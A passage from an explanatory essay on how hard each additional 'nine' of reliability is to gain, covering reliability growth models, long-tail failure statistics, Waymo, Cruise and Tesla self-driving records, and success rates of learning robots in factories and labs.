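That is 10 when s is 2, and 100 when s is 1.5. The table shows the exact share of the original failures that remains:

| Failure modes fixed | Failures left, s = 2 | Failures left, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 23.6% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 0.77% |

The first ten fixes remove most of the failures in both columns, which helps explain why a good demo can come so early. After that, a team with s at 1.5 needs 1,000 fixes to get a better result than a team with s at 2 gets from about 25.

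This model leads back to Duane's power law. A failure mode that occurs once in 1,000 hours typically takes about 1,000 hours to appear, so after T hours engineers have seen most of the modes that occur more often than once in T hours. The number of those modes grows in proportion to T^(1/s). Putting that in place of K gives a failure rate proportional to T^(−(1 − 1/s)), so:

a = 1 − 1/s

With s = 2, a is 0.5, which is Duane's value. With s = 1.5, a is 0.33, almost the same as the handbook's average for systems measured in hours or miles. A long tail would therefore produce the slopes engineers have measured, although this doesn't prove a long tail caused them.

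Software provides more direct evidence. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of defects in the company's programs, which he modelled as occurring at random, each at its own rate. He found that most of the benefit of fixing defects in advance came from a relatively small number of high-rate ones that users ran into early in a program's life. Once a program had accumulated several hundred months of use, he thought a typical user should usually install a fix only after the defect had caused trouble, because fixes introduce new errors.

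A fix is worth making only if the fault it removes would cause more failures than the faults it is likely to introduce. Once the remaining faults are rare enough, the average fix makes the program worse.

### Two cars with the same failure rate

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, illustrates how much the tail matters with two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles (Koopman 2018, in *Software Risk and Autonomy*). One car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each of which turns up once in 100 million miles. The other can meet 100,000 kinds, each of which turns up once in 100 billion miles.

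Each car then drives a billion miles, and its engineers fix every problem they see. The car with 100 kinds of surprise meets each of them about ten times, so with luck the engineers fix them all. The car with 100,000 kinds meets only about 1 percent of them. After the fixes, it still has a surprise every 1.01 million miles, a gain of 0.004 nines.

If all the kinds of surprise are equally common, the rate of surprises falls exponentially as the car drives, so each nine takes the same number of miles. Karpathy's rule then holds exactly, at least on average. Each nine takes 230 million miles for the car with 100 kinds of surprise, but 230 billion for the car with 100,000, even though they started out equally safe.

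Some engineers have found this kind of exponential behaviour in practice. Jaaskelainen (1982), who worked on electronic equipment at Nokia, pointed out that if each round of testing cuts the failure rate by the same ratio, the points on Duane's plot form a curve instead of a straight line. He preferred models based on another engineer's observation that the dominant failures appear exponentially with test time, and reported that they agreed well with practice. A factory robot that handles the same few parts in a fixed cell may have only a few ways to fail, so each nine could take about the same amount of work. A home robot probably has more ways to fail, so its nines are less likely to take equal work.

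The list for a car is extremely long partly because ordinary things combine in unusual ways. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The car should wait for the pedestrian and then go, but it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. A car that knew 100 ordinary street features would face 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Only a few of those would change what the car should do, but nobody knows in advance which.

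Engineers can estimate which kind of car they have by counting how often failures repeat. Using a method due to the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, they take a log of failures from before any fixes and divide the number of failure modes that occurred exactly once by the total number of failures. This gives roughly the share of future failures that will come from modes nobody has seen yet. For Koopman's car with 100,000 kinds of surprise, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises in a billion miles would be one-offs, so fixing everything in the log would still leave about 99 percent of future surprises. The car with 100 kinds would have almost no one-offs.

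A robot company could do this easily with its list of interventions. If half of the entries are problems that occurred only once, fixing every problem on the list will cut the failure rate by only about half, or 0.3 nines.

### How a power law can look like constant work

A power law in exposure can still give a steady march in calendar time. Suppose that the total distance a fleet has driven doubles every D months. The failure rate then falls by the same factor every month, and the time per nine is:

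months per nine = 3.32 × D / a

There are 3.32 doublings in a factor of ten. With a = 0.5 and total exposure doubling every six months, each nine takes 40 months. Karpathy's rough pace at Tesla was one nine every 20 to 30 months. Matching that pace with a = 0.5 would require total exposure to double every 3 to 4.5 months. At the military handbook's average slope of 0.34, exposure would have to double every two to three months.

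A company that goes from a few test vehicles to a large fleet of customers' cars can grow that fast for a while, but not forever, because two nines at a = 0.5 need 10,000 times the exposure and the next two need another factor of 10,000. Once the fleet stops growing, progress slows sharply. At the same a, a fleet that has driven the equivalent of two years at its present size would need another 198 years for its next nine.

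A growing fleet also has more failures in total, even as each machine gets more reliable. At a = 0.5, each additional nine multiplies the fleet's total failures by ten. In a warehouse, that means a lot of jammed bags, which a company can pay people to clear. With cars, it can mean ten times as many crashes, so a car maker can't just put more cars on the road and wait for them to encounter the rare cases, unless safety drivers prevent most of the harm.

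How much extra work this makes for engineers depends on how they fix the failures. If a person has to diagnose each one, ten times the failures means about ten times the work. If the company can retrain the policy on all the failures, 10,000 examples may take little more engineering time than 1,000. The same project could then need 100 times the miles, ten times the failures and about the same number of engineers for each nine, so Karpathy and the technologists Kelly mentions could both be right.

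Generalist's approach might reduce the work further, because it trains one model on recordings from many jobs. If a robot learns to recover a slipping piece of cloth while folding towels, it doesn't need to fail at that again with T-shirts.

Retraining doesn't always work, though. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, without success. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images into driving decisions, because it can be hard to work out which examples would correct an unwanted behavior. He says the matter is unsettled, but if he's right, end-to-end learning reduces the work of making fixes while also making them less reliable.

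### Why a new nine often needs a new method

Finding and fixing faults often stops improving a machine before it is reliable enough. In *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, Jones (2022) of NASA criticises Duane's model for assuming that the failure rate keeps falling throughout the test. He says that reliability usually stops improving, and the machine keeps failing at a low, constant rate because the remaining faults are rare or impossible to correct. He therefore adds a constant to the formula to set a minimum failure rate.

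The military handbook has a way to estimate the ceiling. Engineers decide to correct only some of the faults, and each correction removes only part of the problem:

best time between failures = initial time / (1 − share addressed × effectiveness of fixes)

The share addressed is the fraction of the initial failure rate that comes from faults engineers try to correct. The handbook advises against planning on more than 96 percent. Fixes have removed an average of 70 percent of the failures they were aimed at. At that average, addressing 95 percent of the failure rate can at best make the time between failures about three times as long, a gain of half a nine. Even with 96 percent addressed and the most effective fixes in the handbook's range (85 percent), the time between failures grows only 5.4 times, or 0.7 nines. Software fixes may do better, and engineers can return to faults they only partly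 corrected, but a company can't expect one careful round of repairs to add three nines.

A ceiling like this fits Kelly's point that a new nine needs a new method. Uptime, the share of the year an online service is available, shows why. A service can be down for 8 hours and 46 minutes a year at 99.9 percent, 53 minutes at 99.99 percent, and about five minutes at 99.999 percent.

Suppose a server breaks once a month, and an engineer on call needs 40 minutes to notice the alarm, find the fault and restart the server. That adds up to eight hours of downtime a year, which is just good enough for 99.9 percent. To reach 99.99 percent, the engineer would have to do all of this in under four and a half minutes every time, including at night. No amount of practice will make that possible, so the company has to do something else, such as running a second server that takes over automatically.

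Some causes, such as a software bug, would still take down both servers. If such causes accounted for 1 percent of failures, the service would be up about 99.999 percent of the time. The company would have gained two nines for roughly the price of one extra server and the software that switches between the two servers.

The next nine would be much harder. A third server would hardly help, since most of the remaining downtime would come from failures that hit every server at once. The company would have to change its method again, perhaps by installing new software on a few machines at a time so that a bug can't reach them all. A nine can therefore take little work just after a company adopts a new method, and far more once that method can't reduce downtime much further.

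Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its book on running reliable services, says that one improvement in reliability may cost 100 times more than the one before. The two costs it names are spare machines and engineers' time, which the company could have spent on features that customers notice. A factor of 100 is ten times the largest Kelly reports, but Google says only that an increase this large may happen.

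Over a long project, easier and harder nines could average out to something like Karpathy's constant amount of work, but only if engineers kept finding new methods at a regular pace, which no theory guarantees. The military handbook allows engineers to start a new growth curve only if the test conditions bring in new kinds of failure or the engineering effort is so different that it amounts to a new programme. Generalist's jump from 64 to 99 percent looks more like the start of a new curve than progress along a single one, because GEN-1 changed the training methods and the way the model runs as well as the amount of data.

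The post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* on the forum LessWrong goes further and argues that iterative improvement can't deal with a long tail at all. In its example, engineers drive a car around, fix each problem that comes up, and soon run out of easy problems. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because in the model above with s = 2, a team still gains a nine each time it multiplies its fixes by ten. But it fits Koopman's car with 100,000 kinds of surprise, where a billion miles of testing achieved almost nothing.

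Koopman similarly argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough. The car also needs a way to detect that it has met something new and to stay safe while it is uncertain, he wrote. Kelly says that beyond five nines, engineers are designing for events that nobody has ever seen. Detecting surprises helps there because engineers don't have to predict them.

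The industry has so far responded by adding people. Koopman writes that by 2026, companies had accepted that they couldn't train their cars on every unusual case, and remote assistants now help when a car's software has low confidence in a decision. He has worked on the safety of these cars for about 30 years, and in his opinion full independence for robotaxis is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

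Suppose a car recognises 90 percent of the situations it would get wrong, and the remote assistant then always gives the right answer in time. The car gains one nine without driving any better. If the assistant gets one answer in ten wrong, the gain falls to about 0.7 nines. To gain two nines from remote help, the car would have to recognise at least 99 percent of the situations it would get wrong. But Koopman says learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not trained on.

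Remote help also introduces failures. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 that he attributes to the remote assistant. The assistant had to determine whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The bus had stopped with its red lights on and its stop signs out, and the robotaxi drove past it.

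## How long has each nine taken in self-driving?

Public records give a pace of about seven months to more than 15 years per nine, depending on the company, the years covered and what counts as a failure. Karpathy's pace at Tesla, one nine every 20 to 30 months, is within that range. Cruise, a General Motors company that gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, kept a similar pace in its test reports for a few years. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has been much slower by the same measure.

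### From one good ride to 14 cities

Carnegie Mellon's truck drove itself in 1986. Karpathy had a faultless ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 34 years after the truck and about six years after Karpathy's ride. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

Waymo's mileage grew slowly and then very fast. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year for the next 10 million. The Verge Today reports 7.1 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Waymo's December 2023 data, and 22.2 million by June 2024. The total passed 100 million in July 2025 and reached 271.3 million in June 2026.

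Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, which brought it to 14 cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up, and *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (dpa-AFX, 2026) puts the fleet at more than 4,000 vehicles. The cars gave about 51,000 rides a day in California that month, according to Hubbard's analysis of state filings in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

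The same cars still have trouble with roadworks. In May 2026 Waymo took them off freeways while it improved how they handle construction zones. The next month it recalled 3,871 vehicles after its cars had driven onto closed highways at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. The cars returned to freeways at the end of July. In November California barred them from its freeways because robotaxis had entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

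Waymo's handling of school buses has followed a similar pattern. The company said it had finished updating its software in November 2025, after its cars passed stopped buses in Austin and Atlanta. A year later the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

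Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from its failures involving closed freeway lanes, so they don't appear in any injury statistic. But the company lost all its freeway service because of them.

### How many nines does a human driver have?

Kelly's rough figures for American drivers, one injury per million miles and one death per 100 million, are close to the official ones. The death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, is 8.0 nines per mile. Their mileage for reported injuries works out to about 0.77 per million miles, or 6.1 nines. Drivers have fewer nines if every police-reported crash counts as a failure. In 2022 there were 5.9 million such crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles. That is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, or 5.5 nines.

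But a national average is a poor benchmark for a taxi that works in dense cities. Waymo compares its cars with a human injury rate of 3.77 per million miles, almost five times the national figure. Several choices raise this rate. Waymo counts every vehicle in a crash, as it does for its own cars, and an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. It adjusts for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police. It includes only ordinary streets in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

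All of these baselines are reasonable, but the choice among them changes the estimated reliability of human drivers by 0.7 nines. Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles is slightly better than the national 0.77 and 82 percent better than the local benchmark.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes these comparisons for its driverless miles up to June 2026:

| Event | Humans, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, nines per mile | Waymo, nines per mile |
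|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 6.7 | 8.0 |

Waymo's cars are 0.7 to 1.3 nines ahead of the human benchmark. The lead on serious injuries is the least certain, because Waymo's percentages imply only three serious-injury crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be from 7.5 to 8.6 nines. Waymo's total mileage is still just short of the minimum that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a claim about deaths.

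Waymo employees designed the comparison, but its methods have been peer reviewed, and other people can repeat it because the crash reports are public. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the result doesn't show that Waymo beats a sober, attentive person in a new car. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo doesn't adjust for unreported crashes in the two more severe rows either, but this probably understates its lead there.

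Waymo also counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Front-to-rear collisions make up 88 of roughly 183 injury crashes and are only 48 percent below the benchmark, while injury crashes at intersections are 96 percent below. Some of those 88 must be other drivers hitting a Waymo from behind. Better software can prevent only some of these, so other road users limit how low the failure rate can go.

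Waymo's crash record shows no sign of a further nine. In 2023, with 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo reported 85 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. At 271.3 million miles, the figure is 82 percent. Mileage grew 38-fold, so on Duane's typical slope of 0.5 the crash rate should have fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. The comparison is rough because the early figure rests on few crashes, the benchmark may have changed, and the later figure averages over years of older software, but a gain of that size would probably still have been visible.

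The most likely explanation is that Waymo has used its improvements to take on more difficult driving. A company that keeps its crash rate steady while adding cities and customers is getting better, but that improvement doesn't add nines. New cities seem to have little effect on Waymo's injury rate, which is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five cities with enough data. The human rate varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

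California's figures for all collisions, however minor, hint at recent progress. Hubbard counts 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, down from 291 over fewer miles in the second quarter. That is a gain of about 0.2 nines in three months. The rate was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data, but one good quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

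### How long did each tenfold gain in California take?

The longest public data series on self-driving comes from California, which since 2014 has required companies testing there to report their disengagements. A disengagement happens when the safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or some other concern. Dividing test miles by disengagements gives the average distance between takeovers.

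| Company and period | Miles per disengagement | Nines gained | Months per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, June 2015 to September 2016 | under 2, to over 333 | 2.2 | 7 |
| Cruise, September 2016 to 2020 | over 333, to 28,520 | 1.9 | 23 |
| Waymo, 2016 to 2020 | 5,128, to about 30,000 | 0.8 | 62 |
| Waymo, 2020 to 2021 | about 30,000, to about 7,900 | −0.6 | none gained |
| Waymo, 2021 to 2025 | about 7,900, to 19,234 | 0.4 | 125 |
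| Waymo, 2016 to 2025 | 5,128, to 19,234 | 0.6 | 188 |

Cruise's early figures come from IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, and its 2020 figure comes from The Robot Report, which quotes the company. The first two nines came very fast, but Cruise's cars drove less than five miles in total in June 2015, so the starting rate is based on only a handful of takeovers. The next two nines took about 23 months each, in the middle of Karpathy's range. EnSilica's *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved* reports an even better later year, with nine disengagements in 863,111 miles, or about one per 96,000 miles.

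Waymo never completed a tenfold gain in these years. Its best stretch was a sixfold gain from 2016 to 2020. During that period, Waymo (2019) announced that the distance between disengagements had almost doubled in a year, from 5,595 to 11,017 miles, a pace of 41 months per nine. In 2021 it lost more than half a nine, which the company attributed to introducing a new vehicle, according to TechYes.

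Statisticians have fitted curves to these reports. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) cites an analysis of three years of data, which found that manufacturers had fewer disengagements per mile as they drove more miles but still missed their own targets. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) covers Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), researchers who modelled each car separately found improvement at some manufacturers.

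The 2026 paper also models disengagements per mile as changing by a fixed factor each calendar month, which makes the time per nine easy to work out:

months per nine = −1 / log₁₀(monthly factor)

If the failure rate falls by 10 percent a month, each nine takes 22 months. To match Karpathy's pace, the rate would have to fall by 7 to 11 percent every month for five years. Waymo's disengagement rate fell by an average of 1.2 percent a month from 2016 to 2025.

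### Why disengagements are a poor measure

That 1.2 percent almost certainly understates Waymo's progress. California doesn't require disengagement reports for cars that operate under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. So the 3.3 million miles behind Waymo's 2025 figure are only its test miles, and many were presumably driven with new software, in new vehicles or in new places. Its cars drove ten times as far in California in one quarter of 2026.

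Companies also choose where to test. Waymo's California mileage fell from 635,868 in 2016 to 352,545 in 2017, while its national total doubled to nearly 2 million miles, because it had moved much of its testing to Phoenix (The Robot Report). Honda and Volkswagen had California permits in 2016 but drove no autonomous miles on the state's public roads, preferring to test on private courses or in other states.

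Companies file their own disengagement numbers, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls the result a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things. A cautious safety driver also takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. Cruise and Waymo have both called the reports misleading, though Claims Journal (2020) points out that they were the only standardised measure available to the public.

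Rankings based on disengagement rates can be absurd. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers* lists one disengagement per 19,234 miles for Waymo in 2025, one per 60,682 for Zoox and one per 646 for Nuro. By this measure, Zoox is about three times as reliable as Waymo, and Nuro lost half a nine in a year, falling from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024. The advocacy group treats Nuro's result as alarming, and it may be, but a company could see the same drop after moving its tests to harder streets.

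California says the reports are not for comparing companies. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the California DMV proposes replacing them with reports of more objective events, including police notices for traffic violations, cars that get stuck during driverless testing or service, and hard braking above a defined force. The change should produce better data, but it will end the current series.

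### Where did the driver go?

Karpathy thinks an empty driver's seat is a little deceptive. He told Patel that Waymo and others have elaborate centres of remote staff, and that "we haven't actually removed the person, we've moved them" somewhere out of sight. He said he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

Waymo describes a much smaller role for its remote staff, which it calls "fleet response." For example, when the software can't determine which lane to take, it sends a request to a person, who picks a lane or sketches a path, and the software does the driving.

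Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California's filings for the third quarter of 2026, about one every 206 miles. That is 2.3 nines per mile. Stops occurred in 4 rides in 100, which is 1.4 nines per ride. If any collision counts as a failure instead, the same fleet had 5.2 nines per mile that quarter.

The number of remote staff needed depends on how long each stop takes, which the filings don't include. There were about 73 stops an hour across the state. If each took five minutes (an invented figure), six people would be busy on average. If the cars averaged 25 miles an hour, about 600 were moving at any moment, so each busy person would have covered 100 cars. The real number of staff has to be higher to cover busy periods, and some may watch cars that haven't stopped. Even so, this ratio looks very different from Kelly's picture of one remote minder for each Waymo.

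Karpathy is right that people are still involved, although the driver's job has mostly gone. The need for help hasn't fallen. The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, even though the collision rate dropped by about 40 percent. Waymo therefore gained 0.2 nines that summer if we count collisions, but none if we count calls for help.

### Tesla's route

Tesla took the opposite approach. It sold driver-assistance software that ordinary customers supervise on almost any road, and planned to improve it until it needed no supervision. This gives Tesla enormous mileage and many examples of drivers taking over, but outsiders have very little to measure. IEEE Spectrum called Tesla's early California filing the most mysterious of all. Karpathy's figure of two or three nines at Tesla therefore can't be checked against any public data series.

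Musk's dates have repeatedly been wrong. After the forecasts for 2019 and 2020, he promised unsupervised cars in Austin by the end of 2025. Tesla launched a robotaxi service there in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor, and began testing without monitors in December. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*, the number of unsupervised cars in Austin had peaked at eight and seemed to have fallen to four by March 2026. Bonk (2026) concluded only in August, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be driving itself.

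Tesla's mileage has grown fast since then. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* reports 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and 1 million by 3 September, in six cities in Texas and Florida. Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry a monitor. On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles, but Kothari couldn't establish whether that figure included supervised miles. Crowd-sourced counts put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles.

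Tesla said in July that its unsupervised cars had had no notable incidents, but 380,000 miles is too few for this to be strong evidence. At the human rate that Waymo uses for Austin, 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about 29 percent of the time. The 10 million miles would be far more informative if Tesla published the crashes that occurred during them and separated out the supervised driving.

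In January 2026 Musk put the driving data needed for safe unsupervised driving at about 10 billion miles. Waymo had driven roughly 20 million autonomous miles when it opened in Phoenix, about one five-hundredth as many. The figures don't really conflict, because Waymo used detailed maps and more kinds of sensors to drive in one metropolitan area, while Musk wants cars that depend mainly on cameras to drive almost anywhere. The number of miles a nine takes depends heavily on which of these a company is trying to do.

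*Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo has called the idea of growing a driver-assistance system into full self-driving a "false summit", without naming Tesla. Karpathy told Patel that Tesla's strategy is more scalable and that Waymo got its early start by using many sensors. Waymo competes with Tesla, and Karpathy used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, so neither is neutral. So far Waymo's approach has produced far more driverless miles, while Tesla's has produced far more supervised miles.

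### Did each nine take the same effort?

Even for Waymo, the time per nine depends heavily on what counts as a failure. At one nine every 20 to 30 months, Waymo would have gained 4.8 to 7.2 nines in the twelve years since Karpathy's 2014 ride. If a failure is a serious-injury crash, Waymo now has about 8.0 nines per mile, so that pace fits if the 2014 car had between 0.8 and 3.2. That is possible, but nobody measured that car's failure rate.

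If each call for remote help counts as a failure, Waymo has only 2.3 nines per mile today. Its car could already drive around Palo Alto without a fault in 2014, so it surely had more than zero nines then. By this measure, Waymo has gained fewer than 2.3 nines in twelve years, or less than one every five years.

Waymo also kept changing its vehicles and the places they drive. The new vehicle in 2021 coincided with a loss of 0.6 nines in the disengagement series, about as much as Waymo gained from 2016 to 2025. In Denver and San Diego, it is starting with another new vehicle, the Ojai minivan, and the sixth generation of its driving system. The number of census tracts in its California filings more than tripled in one quarter of 2026, from 1,796 to 6,298, although the rollout there will be gradual.

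Cruise took 23 months per nine and Waymo took 62, but the work per nine could have been the same if Cruise did nearly three times as much each month. Kelly estimates that Waymo has spent about $25 billion in total. Dividing that among the nines would require yearly spending figures and failure rates for each software version on a fixed set of roads. Without those, we can't tell from the self-driving record whether each nine takes the same effort or ten times as much as the last.

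## How reliable are robots that learn their skills, as of late 2026?

The best learning robots now succeed in 99 percent or more of attempts at one fixed task in one place, but they finish a little over half of whole chores in homes they have never worked in. Nearly all of these figures come from the companies that make the robots or the models that control them, and many are reported without the number of attempts.

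### One task at a time

Generalist's GEN-1 is a good example of high reliability on narrow tasks. Its 99 percent average matches the results on just three tasks, which also show how GEN-0 did with and without pretraining (the general training a model gets before engineers adapt it to a task):

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
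| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Comparing the two versions of GEN-0 is a fair test of pretraining, which cut the average failure rate from 81 to 36 percent, a gain of about 0.35 nines. GEN-1 then cut the rate from 36 to 1 percent, a gain of 1.6 nines. An outsider can't tell what produced that larger gain, because Generalist added data and computing power, let the model learn from its own experience, brought in human guidance and changed how the model runs while the robot is working.

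GEN-1 also folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0. A robot folding nonstop at that speed would fold about 300 boxes an hour, so with a 99 percent success rate it would still fail about three times an hour.

DYNA Robotics, whose robots fold napkins and towels for commercial laundries, has the longest record on a narrow task. Epoch AI considers it the strongest evidence of sustained work in this field. In one 24-hour run, a DYNA robot folded more than 850 napkins with no human interventions and a 99.4 percent success rate, or about five bad folds. DYNA's robots then folded more than 200,000 towels for ten customers in three months, with a 99 percent acceptance rate for quality. A laundry can probably tolerate the roughly 2,000 towels that fell short.

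### How does a robot learn from practice?

Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6 model, from November 2025, adds practice to learning from demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a cycle that starts from a policy trained on demonstrations:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts an expert watches and takes over the controls when the robot goes wrong.
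2. Engineers use these attempts to train a second network, called a value function. From the camera images and the instruction, it estimates how many time steps remain until the task is done. Failed attempts get a large penalty, so situations that usually end in failure score badly.
3. The value function then grades the robot's actions by whether they brought success closer than expected.
4. Engineers retrain the policy on all the attempts, good and bad, with the grade attached to each action as a short text label. When the robot goes back to work, they set the label to "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that earned good grades.

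For an attempt that ends in success, the grade in step 3 is called the advantage, and comes down to:

advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps taken

Suppose the value function estimates that a robot folding a shirt has 300 steps to go, which is six seconds at 50 steps a second. If the estimate is 240 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is 300 − 240 − 50 = 10, so the robot did better than expected. If a corner slips and the estimate is 290 instead, the advantage is −40. The label is positive if the advantage is above a threshold engineers set for each task.

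The labels make failed attempts useful, because the policy can learn what a bad action looks like without copying it. The team labels every human correction as positive, assuming that experts correct well. But they don't expect corrections alone to be enough, since a person taking over disrupts the robot's work and does little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. Corrections mostly deal with large mistakes, and the robot's own attempts improve the details.

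The gains varied by task:

- **T-shirts and shorts:** The robots practised for two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections. The first round took the success rate above 90 percent. The second mostly made the robots faster, and over both rounds the number of items folded per hour rose by half.
- **Cardboard boxes:** Each round had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an expert ready to step in. Output fell after the first round, then reached about twice its original level after the second. The final policy folded and labelled boxes correctly about 90 percent of the time, and most of the remaining failures came from running out of time.
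- **Button-up shirts and double espressos:** Practice more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate.
- **One orange T-shirt:** The team laid the shirt out in a way that often defeated the earlier policy, and required the collar to end up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time.

Halving the failure rate adds 0.3 nines, so gaining a full nine would take more than three halvings. The experiments don't show whether further practice would keep halving the rate. People also still have to judge the attempts, make corrections and reset the scene during practice. If each box took the full ten minutes allowed, one round of 960 attempts would take 160 robot-hours.

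The success rates also depend on where the task begins and ends. Physical Intelligence's box task includes fetching the flat cardboard, attaching a label and stacking the finished box in a crate. Generalist's 99 percent success rate is for folding boxes, and its 12-second time covers only the folding. The two companies' results therefore don't show that one robot is a nine better than the other.

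### Robots on production lines

Factory deployments test whether these rates hold up at work, but the best-documented ones don't always have a published success rate. For ten months in 2025, the American company Figure ran its Figure 02 humanoid robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. According to BMW figures in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robot handled more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, during the production of more than 30,000 cars.

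That is 72 parts an hour, or three per car, so the robot was working steadily. But the total doesn't show how often it failed, because it is consistent with both a 99 percent success rate, which would mean 900 misplaced parts, or one every 83 minutes, and a 99.9 percent rate, which would mean 90, or one every 14 hours. BMW also put up extra barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage, so some of the robot's reliability may have come from changes to the building.

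Google DeepMind gives a 96 percent success rate for its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model in what it calls a pilot, on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The model controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, which took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and arranged them on trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports the success rate but not the number of attempts.

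It is also unclear whether the 96 percent refers to brackets or trays. If a tray held ten brackets (an invented figure) and the robot placed 96 percent of brackets correctly (1.4 nines), it would fill only 66 percent of trays without an error. If it instead filled 96 percent of these trays correctly, it would place 99.6 percent of brackets correctly (2.4 nines).

DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, and says the model's success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than those of earlier versions. Relative gains like these can't be converted into nines without the starting rate. Doubling a success rate from 45 to 90 percent adds about 0.7 nines, while doubling it from 10 to 20 percent adds about 0.05.

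The highest figure comes from AGIBOT, a Shanghai company whose humanoids work at a Longcheer Technology electronics factory in Nanchang. The Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa* reports that four of its G2 robots carried out final quality checks on tablets during an eight-hour shift, handling 310 units an hour with a success rate above 99.9 percent and coping with parts up to a centimetre out of place. If each unit was one attempt, the shift had about 2,480 attempts. Even if all of them had succeeded, that would only establish a success rate of at least 99.88 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence.

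A longer test fixed that problem. According to TRT Haber's *İnsansı robotlardan tarihi sınav*, the robots worked for more than 64 hours over six days, with a live broadcast, and completed 99.99 percent of more than 60,000 tasks. About six failures in that many tasks would support a success rate of at least about 99.98 percent, if the scoring was sound. The company ran the test and counted the failures itself. Industrial robots have repeated fixed motions reliably for decades, so part of this result may come from conventional engineering.

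### The same robot in a shop

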